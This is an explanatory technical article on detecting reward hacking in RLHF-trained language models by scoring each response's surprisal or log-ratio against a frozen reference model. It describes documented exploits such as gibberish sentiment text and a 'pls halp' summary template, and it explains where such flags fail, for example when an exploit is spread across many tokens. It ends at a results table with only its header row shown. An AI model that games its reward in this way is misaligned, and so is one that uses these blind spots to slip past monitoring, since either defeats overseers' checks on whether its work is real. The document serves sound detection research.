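# Low likelihood under the reference model as a sign of reward hacking in single responses

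## Reward hacking, reference models and the idea behind the flag

Reward hacking happens when a system in training raises its measured score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. A language model might produce an answer that an automatic scorer rates highly but a careful reader would not, because it is padded, flatters the user, or in extreme cases is barely language. Catching such answers normally requires people to read them, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper proposal is to use the version of the model from before this training, which developers already have, and flag an answer as a possible hack if that version would almost never have written it. Very few experiments have tested this flag directly. Most arguments for and against it rest on derivations or on experiments run for other reasons.

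### Training against a learned reward

Most of the relevant work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three stages of RLHF as applied to InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 to follow users' instructions.

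The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and developers train a pretrained language model to imitate those answers. The resulting SFT model answers prompts passably, and developers keep a frozen copy of it as the reference model. For any prompt $x$, the reference model gives the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ of producing response $y$.

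In the second stage, developers build the reward model. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second network to score each response to a prompt. They trained it so that the difference between two responses' scores gives the log odds that a labeler would prefer the first to the second. Most of the ranked responses came from SFT models, so the reward model's training data consist largely of the kind of text the reference model produces.

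The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The model in training, now called the policy and written $\pi$, starts as a copy of the reference model. It produces responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Nobody labels anything at this stage: Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here with no human judgements attached. The policy is on its own with the reward model, apart from one restraint, which appears as the second term of the training objective:

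$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is an average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log-ratio

$$\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

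With natural logarithms, the log-ratio is measured in nats. The policy produces a response with a log-ratio of 10 nats about 22,000 times as often as the reference model would. The weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.05$, every 20 nats of log-ratio lowers the reward by one point.

### Proxy reward up, gold reward down

The reward model's score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the gold reward, the actual quality of the response. Experimenters have to measure the gold reward in some other way, with human judges, a trusted test or a stronger reward model. The gap between the two is substantial even before anyone optimises against the proxy. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of their labelers' preferences and tested them on the others', the models predicted the preferred response about 70%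 of the time. Part of that shortfall reflects disagreement among the labelers, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Here, reward hacking means that the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define it in nearly the same way in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, as optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy score and a degraded true objective. They also apply the definition to training where the proxy is a program, such as a set of unit tests for code, rather than a learned model. Because this definition describes changes over a training run, it doesn't apply directly to a single response. The corresponding term for a single response is an exploit, which is a response whose proxy reward is high because the proxy is wrong. An improvement is a response that is better, by the gold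 reward, than what the reference model usually gives.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues reported an early and severe case of reward hacking in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier fitted to Amazon reviews as the reward. When they removed the KL penalty, the policy's continuations of different passages all opened with "! These These These sound flowed instantly", and the average score corresponded to a 99.97% probability of being positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety still produced gibberish. A model of ordinary prose would assign such a string a very low probability, which is roughly the intuition behind the flag.

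Exploits can still be intelligible. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising some much harder against the reward model than others, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after heavier optimisation, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences. At a KL divergence of 250, the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts, but they followed a single odd template: someone "stubbornly" does something, then a triple question mark, then a plea ending in "pls halp".

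Human comparisons are too expensive for tracing this rise and fall in any detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies. Scoring a response with the gold model costs almost nothing, so they could track both the proxy and gold rewards throughout the run.

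The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it at first, levelled off and then fell. (The same thing happened with best-of-$n$ sampling, a method that involves no training of the policy.) For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold reward well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, and $b$ does not depend on the penalty weight $\beta$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so a smaller $b$ lets training go further before quality starts to fall. Larger proxy models had smaller $b$. Policy size had little effect on where the peak lay, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached it at almost the same KL divergence.

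Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to the reward model working outside the range of its training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps, and the policy will learn to produce overlong answers. This is an interpretation of the curves, which they present as an expectation, not a measurement. The set-up also captures only the proxy's errors relative to the gold model, so it misses any error that the gold model shares with its human labelers.

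The same basic pattern appears in methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4 to judge summaries. Summary quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the runs with the weakest constraint on divergence did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse from there.

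### A penalty on every response

The objective above contains an average over all responses, but that is not how the penalty enters the computation. Ziegler and colleagues, who credited the idea of a KL constraint to earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, subtracted it from the reward of each response separately:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The average of the second term over the policy's responses is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so maximising the average of $R$ is the same as maximising the objective. In their summarisation runs the reference was a pretrained model. Stiennon and colleagues used the same formula with the supervised model as the reference, and gave two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs from becoming too different from the ones they had trained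 the reward model on. The flag is based mostly on the second reason, but applies it as a test after training instead of as a restraint during training.

Later recipes split the term further, into one part for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty per token with the stated aim of limiting over-optimisation of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes a recipe of the same form with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for larger reward models on the grounds that those are harder to over-optimise. The per-token estimate is still the textbook account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A training run of this kind therefore already computes the log-ratio for every response it samples, along with the reference model's log-probability that goes into it. Adding the flag requires choosing a threshold, but no new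 model or labels.

The penalty doesn't make the flag redundant, because an exploit can gain more reward than the penalty takes away. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response with a log-ratio of 100 nats loses 5 points. If the reward model overrates that response by more than 5 points, training will still push the policy towards it. Experiments also give reason to doubt the penalty. Gao and colleagues ran most of their training without one, and when they varied it, the gold reward at any given KL divergence stayed the same, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their particular settings, but Rafailov and colleagues also describe the penalty as inadequate, on its own, to prevent reward hacking.

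### Why the average is not enough

Developers can use a run's average KL divergence to decide when to stop training if they know roughly the divergence at which the gold reward peaks for their reward model. But the average doesn't show which responses to read, and it can obscure a severe but rare problem. Suppose a policy has found an exploit that works on one prompt in a hundred, and each response that uses it has a log-ratio of 50 nats. Those responses add half a nat to the average, which is easily lost in the ordinary drift of a training run, even though each one has a much higher log-ratio than the responses around it.

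Gao and colleagues argue that some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence, which is an average, without affecting either reward, whereas a very small, well-aimed change could alter the policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it concerns whole policies rather than single responses. It gives some support for seeking a finer signal than the average. It also slightly weakens the case for the flag, since a change that adds few nats overall may add few to each response too.

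The flag is based on the hypothesis that exploits are responses the reference model rarely produces, because the proxy reward is least reliable on such responses. The objection is that the reference model also rarely produces responses better than its usual ones, and the purpose of training is to produce those better responses.

One early experiment gives the objection some support. Stiennon and colleagues checked whether the supervised model's log-probability could predict which of two summaries people would prefer. On pairs sampled from fully trained policies, it agreed with the labelers half the time or less, compared with 62% for their reward models. This didn't test the flag itself, because the pairs were ordinary summaries and the flag would mark only responses in the extreme low-likelihood tail. A score that is useless for ranking typical answers could still be informative there.

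## How the score is computed for one response

A flag needs one number for each response, and there are two candidates. One is surprisal, which measures how improbable the response is under the reference model:

$$s(x,y) = -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

The other is the log-ratio from the training penalty. It equals the reference model's surprisal minus the policy's surprisal for the same response. No probability exceeds 1, so the policy's surprisal can't be negative, and the log-ratio can't be larger than the reference model's surprisal. A response with a log-ratio of 50 nats therefore has a surprisal of at least 50 nats under the reference model, but a response with a surprisal of 50 nats under that model can have a log-ratio of zero.

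### Where the two scores disagree

Suppose a prompt asks for a random eight-digit number, and both models give every digit an equal chance. Any particular answer has a probability of one in a hundred million under each model. Its surprisal is 18.4 nats, but its log-ratio is zero because training has not changed its probability. Any long piece of free writing also has high surprisal, since both models would be very unlikely to produce that exact text again, and this is not evidence of reward hacking.

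The opposite case is a response that the reference model gives fairly often and the policy gives nearly always. If a prompt asks for a paragraph of advice, the reference model's answers might usually have surprisals around 100 nats, but one time in a hundred it gives a stock refusal with a surprisal of only 4.6 nats. If the policy has learned to refuse every time, the refusal's log-ratio is also 4.6 nats, the highest it can be. A surprisal threshold low enough to catch the refusal would also flag almost every proper answer. The log-ratio at least reflects the change, although 4.6 nats is not much.

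Surprisal can be computed for any text because it requires only the reference model. This includes the winner of a best-of-$n$ selection, where there is no trained policy. The log-ratio also requires the response's probability under the policy that wrote it.

### Adding up the tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

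$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

The surprisal of a response is the sum of $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})$ over its tokens, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response. The last term is for the marker that ends the text. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) writes this term out separately. Leaving it out would hide an abrupt ending, because the tokens before a mid-sentence break may all be ordinary.

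Consider a response of five tokens, with these probabilities:

| Position | Policy | Reference model | Surprisal (nats) | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.80 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Whole response | 0.41 | 0.00027 | 8.22 | 7.33 |

The policy would write this response 41% of the time, and the reference model about once in 3,700 attempts. The log-ratio is about 7.3 nats, and 6.8 of them come from the third token. The two models assign nearly the same probabilities to the other four tokens.

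The KL penalty uses the sum, but the mean or maximum of the token values can also serve as the score. Here the mean is 1.5 nats per token and the maximum is 6.8 nats. In such a short response, all three stand out. If the response continued for another 195 tokens at an unremarkable 0.1 nats each, the sum would rise to 26.8 nats, the same as for a harmless 268-token response with 0.1 nats at every token. The mean would drop to 0.13 nats, barely above the harmless response's 0.1, so only the maximum would still separate the two.

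The maximum also has faults. A longer response has more chances to contain an extreme token, which could be a rare surname as easily as part of an exploit. The maximum also misses exploits spread across many tokens. For example, a padded answer might contribute 0.2 nats at each of 500 positions, for a total of 100 nats, without any single token standing out. The right choice depends on the form of exploit one expects, and it makes sense to record both the sum and the maximum.

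### k1, k2 and k3

Training software often records something other than the plain log-ratio. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described three quantities that a program can compute from each sample and then average to estimate the KL divergence. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)/\pi(y|x)$, they are

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r-1) - \log r.$$

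He wanted good averages. Whether any of the three is a good score for a single response is a separate matter.

The first, $k_1$, is the log-ratio itself. It is negative whenever the reference model gives the response a higher probability than the policy does. Schulman says this happens for half of all samples, which is about right when the two distributions nearly coincide. In his two test cases, which use pairs of normal distributions, the share is 48% when the KL divergence is 0.005 and 31% when it is 0.5. Large negative values are rare among the policy's own responses. The average of $r$ over those responses is at most 1, so the chance of a log-ratio below $-c$ nats is at most $e^{-c}$, which is about 0.7% for $c = 5$.

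A negative value is useful for flagging because it means that training has made the response less probable, so the response is a poor candidate for something the policy learned in order to raise its reward. Squaring the log-ratio, as $k_2$ does, removes the sign. The third token in the example has a $k_2$ of 23.1, and it would have the same $k_2$ if the two probabilities were swapped, with the policy giving the token 0.001 and the reference model 0.9.

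$k_3$ is also never negative, but it grows much faster when the log-ratio is negative than when it is positive. When the log-ratio is large and positive, $r$ is close to zero and $k_3$ is about one nat less than the log-ratio, so the third token scores 5.8. With the probabilities swapped, $r$ is 900 and the token scores 892. A flag based on $k_3$ would put a response containing that token at the top of the list, even though the token is far more likely under the reference model than under the policy.

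Schulman preferred $k_3$ because it was more stable than $k_1$. In his test at a KL divergence of 0.005, single values of $k_1$ had a standard deviation 20 times the true divergence, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. At a divergence of 0.5, $k_3$ was only slightly more stable than $k_1$ (1.7 times the true divergence, compared with 2 times), and $k_2$ overstated the divergence by a quarter. Policies trained with RLHF usually diverge from their reference models by much more than 0.5.

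Amini and colleagues compared the two estimators at such distances. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, the $k_1$ estimate of the average KL divergence was 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the $k_3$ estimate was 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. (In theory $k_3$ has the right average too, and they attribute the shortfall to numerical instability.) The extreme values often came from rare negative reviews that had a fairly high probability under the original model. A flag should not pick out these responses, because the reference model was likely to write them.

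As a remedy, Amini and colleagues propose computing the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position and adding these up. This score is never negative and takes little extra compute, since both models produce the full distributions anyway. In their test it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. It estimates the average more smoothly, but it is worse at detecting a rare event in a single response. This is because it measures how far the models differ at the positions the response passes through, regardless of which tokens the policy chose there. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of writing a token that opens an exploit, and the reference model has a chance of one in ten million. When the policy does write it, the log-ratio at that position is 11.5 nats, but the exact divergence there is only 0.1.

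### What recent training work adds

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly studied whether these estimators push the policy in the right direction when they are part of the training objective. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with $k_1$ or $k_3$ as the penalty. They either subtracted the penalty from the reward, as in Ziegler and colleagues' formula, or added it to the loss, which the software differentiates directly. Only $k_1$ in the reward gives a correct gradient on average, and training with it was stable and produced the best models. Placing $k_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty weight. Training with $k_1$ in the loss was often unstable, because its gradient there averages to zero and adds only noise.

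Training with $k_3$ in the loss was stable but produced weaker models than training with $k_1$ in the reward. With $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen2.5-7B trained with $k_1$ in the reward did 6% better on mathematics and 19% better on college science questions, in relative terms.

Shah and colleagues left out $k_2$, but two later papers, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), derive that it has the right gradient but the wrong average value, and that the reverse holds for $k_3$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines them into a term with the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the estimators to whole responses instead of tokens, and only $k_2$ trained stably there. This fits the formulas, because $k_3$ contains the exponential of the log-ratio, which can be far from zero for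 a whole response.

Having a correct gradient doesn't make $k_2$ a good score for one response, because the gradient matters only in training and the flag doesn't train anything. Readers of a training log should check which KL quantity it contains. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, uses $k_3$ as a separate loss term, while the algorithms RLOO and Reinforce++ build $k_1$ into the reward. Per-response KL values from a GRPO run are therefore probably $k_3$, and anyone using them should recompute the log-ratio.

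The sign of the log ratio also needs checking, because *SeRL* prints all three formulas with the policy's probability in the numerator of the ratio, where Schulman's version has the reference model's. This doesn't change $k_2$, but the third token in the example would get a $k_1$ of $-6.8$ and a $k_3$ of 892.

### Long answers and open questions

Even correctly computed scores are hard to compare across responses, most obviously because responses differ in length. If the reference model's own tokens have an average surprisal of 1.5 nats, a typical 20-token answer has a total surprisal of 30 nats and a typical 300-token answer has 450, so a fixed threshold on the sum would mostly flag long answers. Dividing by length removes this effect but brings back the dilution described above. It also removes a real signal when length itself is the exploit.

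Prompts differ as well. A question with one short correct answer leaves the reference model little choice, so even 8 nats of surprisal is unusual. A request for a poem leaves a great deal of choice, and hundreds of nats are normal. The relevant baseline is the entropy of the reference model for that prompt:

$$H(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

The entropy $H(x)$ is the average surprisal of the reference model's own answers, so a response is surprising only if its surprisal is well above that average. Within a response, the entropy of the next token is high at the start of a sentence and low in the middle of a fixed phrase or a line of code.

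The log-ratio is less sensitive to all this because tokens that are hard to predict usually have low probabilities under both models, which partly cancel in the ratio. But it still grows with length if training has shifted the policy a little at every position.

### Raw likelihood as a novelty detector

The flag is a kind of novelty detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those a model learned from. Researchers have tried treating low likelihood as a sign of novelty, with poor results. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that a model's likelihoods alone cannot identify its training data or inputs like them. In the best-known case, models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection than to CIFAR-10 images.

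These were image models, but language models may have the same problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the failure as common to several families of generative model, including autoregressive ones, which predict each piece of the data from the pieces before it. Language models belong to that family. The 2018 paper suggested that the failure occurred because its models had captured low-level statistics and not the content of the pictures. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem as most likely when the new data are simpler than the training data. A bland or repetitive answer would be the text counterpart of a simple picture.

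In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) distinguish the region where a model's probability is highest from its typical set, which is where its samples fall. This distinction applies directly to text. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a surprisal of 10.5 nats, but that sequence turns up only about once in 38,000 runs. Nearly all runs contain around ten tails, and a run with exactly ten has a surprisal of 32.5 nats, which is also the entropy. A run of 100 heads is therefore suspicious even though it is the most probable sequence.

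Nalisnick and colleagues built a test on this idea that compares an input's likelihood with the range of likelihoods that normal data receive. It detected the foreign data in several of the cases where raw likelihood had failed. For the flag, this means that surprisal can be too low as well as too high. A policy that repeats one safe phrase for a whole page may produce text with far lower surprisal than anything the reference model would write at that length. A two-sided threshold would catch this text, which a one-sided threshold misses, but it would also flag answers that are merely plain.

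Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) provide the closest evidence from language models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news articles, then tested whether the perplexity of its summaries could be used to tell those articles from articles and conversations from other sources. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input from another source scores higher than a randomly chosen BBC article, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

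Perplexity scored 0.909 on Reddit stories and 0.851 on chat dialogues. On news from other publishers, it scored 0.665 for one collection and 0.424 for another, drawn from CNN and the Daily Mail. The 0.424 is worse than guessing, because the model generally assigned lower perplexity to the CNN and Daily Mail articles than to articles from its own domain. For a translation model tested on nine other datasets, the scores ranged from 0.343 to 0.657.

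Perplexity also lost most of its value as a guide to quality. Its rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries, taking lower perplexity as better, was 0.256 on BBC articles and 0.068 on the chat dialogues. Scores based on the model's internal representations were much better at detecting foreign inputs, and one of them reached 0.958 or higher on all five summarisation sets. When Ren and colleagues pooled familiar and foreign inputs, combining such a score with perplexity predicted quality better than perplexity alone.

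These results count against raw likelihood, but they aren't a test of the flag. Ren and colleagues' model scored summaries it had just written, and a model tends to give its own output a high probability whatever the input. For the flag, the reference model scores text from a different model that was trained towards a different objective, which is an easier setting for a likelihood score. The drop in correlation still suggests some caution with prompts unlike those in the supervised fine-tuning data, where the reference model's probabilities probably mean less.

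### Ranking against the reference model's own answers

The simplest correction replaces the absolute surprisal with a rank. For a response $y$ to prompt $x$:

1. Sample $K$ responses to $x$ from the reference model.
2. Compute the surprisal of each sample and of $y$ under the reference model.
3. Count the samples whose surprisal is at least as high as that of $y$. Call this number $m$.
4. Compute $p = (m+1)/(K+1)$. A small $p$ marks an unusual response.

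The earlier five-token response has a surprisal of 8.2 nats. Let $K = 99$. If the prompt was a yes-or-no question and none of the 99 samples has a surprisal above 5 nats, then $p = 0.01$. If the prompt asked for a five-word slogan and 60 of the samples have a surprisal of at least 8.2 nats, then $p = 0.61$ and the response is ordinary.

If $y$ had come from the reference model, it would be equally likely to take any place in the order, so the chance of getting $p \le 0.01$ would be at most 1% for any prompt and any shape of distribution. This guarantee covers only responses from the reference model, so it doesn't limit how often the flag marks good responses from the policy.

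The main drawback is the compute needed to generate $K$ samples per prompt in a large training run. $p$ also can't go below $1/(K+1)$, so with 99 samples, a response the reference model would write once in a thousand attempts looks the same as one it would write once in a trillion. Length still affects $p$, because a response longer than all the samples will usually rank as the most surprising. Ranking by mean surprisal or comparing only with samples of similar length reduces this effect.

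Ren and colleagues also used percentile ranks, but they ranked over a whole dataset to put two scores on the same scale before adding them. Ranking across prompts doesn't account for how open-ended each prompt is.

The procedure doesn't transfer directly to the log-ratio. The log-ratio's average over the reference model's own samples is −KL(reference ‖ policy), which is zero or negative, so almost any response from a trained policy would rank high among those samples. Comparing the response's log-ratio with those of other responses from the policy to the same prompt is more informative.

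### A z-score for each response

The second correction needs no extra samples. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao et al., 2023) introduced it to tell machine-written text from human writing. The model's full next-token distribution gives the expected log-probability at each position, and the score measures how far the actual tokens' log-probabilities depart from those expected values. The steps below use the reference model as the scoring model.

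First, run the reference model once over the prompt and the response, and keep the probability of every possible token $v$ at every position. Then compute the mean and variance of the log-probability at each position:

$$\mu_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v|x,y_{<t})\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v|x,y_{<t})$$

$$\sigma_t^2 = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v|x,y_{<t})\log^2\pi_{\text{ref}}(v|x,y_{<t}) - \mu_t^2$$

The mean $\mu_t$ is minus the entropy at that position. Finally, add up over positions and standardise:

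$$z = \frac{\sum_t\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t}) - \sum_t\mu_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

A high $z$ means the tokens were more probable than expected. Bao and colleagues look for high values to detect machine text, which tends to consist of probable tokens. A detector for unusual responses instead flags strongly negative values.

The five-token example shows what the correction does. Assume that at every position the reference model splits its probability between just two tokens, so that at position 3 it gives 0.999 to the token the policy didn't produce. The response then has an expected log-probability of $-2.3$ and a standard deviation of 0.92, which gives $z = -6.4$. Now change only position 3, so that the reference model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 equally good words. The word in the response still has a probability of 0.001, and the response's surprisal is still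 8.2 nats, but the expected log-probability drops to $-9.2$ and $z$ becomes $+1.1$. The score changes because the reference model almost ruled out the word in the first case, while in the second the word is one of many acceptable ones. The log-ratio is 7.3 nats in both cases, because the policy gives that word a much higher probability than the reference model does.

The normal curve is an unreliable way to convert $z$ to a probability. Under that curve, a $z$ of $-6.4$ or lower would occur less than once in a billion responses, yet in the two-token version the reference model would choose the odd third token once in a thousand. The approximation improves with length, but a few positions where the reference model is nearly certain of the next token can make it inaccurate. It's safer to compute $z$ for some of the reference model's own responses and set the threshold from those values.

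The $z$-score is also conditioned on the earlier part of the response. Once a response starts following an odd template, the template makes later tokens predictable, so they look normal. The same is true for summed surprisal, so most of the evidence in both scores comes from the point where the response departs from normal text.

Bao and colleagues' results show how much the baseline matters, although for a different task, telling machine text from human text. They averaged AUROC over five source models and three kinds of text, with each source model scoring its own output. Mean log-probability alone reached 0.868, entropy alone was no better than guessing at 0.505, and the $z$-score reached 0.989. On Wikipedia passages from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, log-probability alone scored 0.500 and the $z$-score 0.877. Nearly all the benefit came from subtracting the expected value. Dividing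 by the standard deviation added only 0.002 on average, though it made scores from different models and datasets easier to compare.

Accuracy also rose steadily with the length of the passage, so scores for very short responses deserve less trust.

The reported values of $z$ are around 3 for machine text and around 0 for human text, but the machine-text value should be reused as a threshold only with care. For a response sampled from the model without any adjustment, each term $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t}) - \mu_t$ has an expected value of zero, so $z$ should also be around 0. A typical value of 3 suggests that the machine passages were sampled with a procedure that favours probable tokens.

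*Glimpse* (2024) extends the statistic to commercial models whose full distributions are not public, by estimating the missing probabilities. *FIBER* (2026) uses it as the main signal for detecting machine text, keeping it as a continuous score instead of converting it to a yes-or-no decision. A developer with a frozen reference model has the full distributions and can compute the exact version. Bao and colleagues found that the exact version was about 10% faster than a version based on 10,000 random draws, with almost identical accuracy.

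### Errors that look like a signal

The score is a sum of small differences over hundreds of tokens, so a minor mismatch between the two models' set-ups can produce a large false log-ratio.

The chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, is easy to get wrong. If the policy generated its response with one template and the reference model scores it with another, or with none, the reference model is in effect predicting the continuation of a different document. Shah and colleagues sensibly list the untrained Qwen2.5-7B twice among their baselines, once with a chat template and once without. For the flag, both models must receive exactly the same tokens, including any system instructions.

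Sampling temperature causes a subtler error. Temperatures below 1 make probable tokens more probable, and some software records the adjusted probabilities. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.69 and 0.31. Comparing the adjusted probabilities with the unadjusted ones gives an average log-ratio of 0.018 nats per token, or 5.5 nats over 300 such tokens, when it should be zero because both come from the same model. Both log-probabilities should use the same temperature, normally 1.

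The program that generates text and the program that trains the model can also give slightly different probabilities for the same weights, for instance because they round numbers differently. Over 1,000 tokens, random errors of 0.01 nats per token mostly cancel and add up to about 0.3 nats, but a consistent error of that size adds up to 10 nats. These errors can enter the score when the policy's probabilities come from one program and the reference model's from the other, so it's better to rescore the finished response under both models with the same software.

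A related mismatch arises when training and sampling run in parallel, as in set-ups tested by Shah and colleagues, because the policy has been updated since the response was written. The log-ratio under the current policy then no longer averages to that policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The same applies to text from any other source. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ computed on tokens that the policy did not sample is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL divergence. A log-ratio for such text still compares two probabilities, but it is no longer a share of the policy's KL divergence.

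Most of these errors show up in a simple check. The reference model generates responses in place of the policy, using the usual generation software, and the full pipeline scores them. Every log-ratio should be zero, the $z$-scores should average about zero, and the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

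## Why exploits are often improbable under the reference model

Even a correctly computed score is useful only if exploits tend to receive high values. The argument that they do starts from the reward model's training data, in which labelers mostly compare responses from the reference model or models close to it. Labelers therefore see the reference model's common faults many times, and the reward model learns to penalize them. In 60,000 responses from the reference model, a fault with a probability of 1% will appear about 600 times, but a fault with a probability of $e^{-50}$ will almost certainly never appear. The reward model must then extrapolate from other text to assign a reward to the rarer fault.

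The resulting error may be in either direction, but training makes underrated responses rarer and overrated ones more common. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, all equally good. The reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 990 responses that resemble its training data and 3 on the 10 that don't. Each error is as likely to be negative as positive, yet the top-scoring response is one of the 10 unfamiliar ones about 97% of the time.

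This derivation can fail in practice. A reward model might extrapolate well. Labelers might also like the fault, in which case many examples of it won't teach the reward model to penalize it, and the exploit may be common under the reference model.

The argument is also about kinds of response, whereas the flag scores an exact text. If responses of some kind have total probability $q$ under the reference model, each of them has a surprisal of at least $-\log q$, so every exploit of a rare kind has high surprisal. But a long response can have high surprisal even if its kind is common.

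### Reward-model accuracy on unsupported responses

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models are less accurate on improbable responses. They trained a gold reward model from Llama 3 8B on 57,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and used it to relabel 30,000 examples. They then trained three proxy reward models on these examples, starting from GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), TinyLlama (1.1 billion) and ShearedLlama (2.7 billion). The policy started as Alpaca-7B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

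Each proxy is a language model with a design called ScoreLM. It keeps the layer that predicts the next token and adds a second layer that outputs the reward. Its training loss is the usual preference loss plus 0.01 times the next-token loss on the same data, so the next-token layer learns to imitate the text in the reward model's training set. Keeping the next-token layer had almost no effect on the accuracy of the reward.

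They call a token unsupported if its next-token probability is zero, and a response unsupported if it contains at least one such token. A network's estimates are never exactly zero, so they used a threshold of 0.0001, which is a surprisal of 9.2 nats for one token. Their test is therefore close to flagging any response whose maximum token surprisal exceeds 9.2 nats. The odd third token in the earlier five-token example, with a probability of 0.001, would still count as supported.

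Dai and colleagues then ran PPO without a KL penalty and collected all the responses it generated. They paired each one with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response. They did this for three runs with different random seeds:

| Run | Agreement, supported responses | Agreement, unsupported responses | Ratio of error rates |
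|---|---|---|---|
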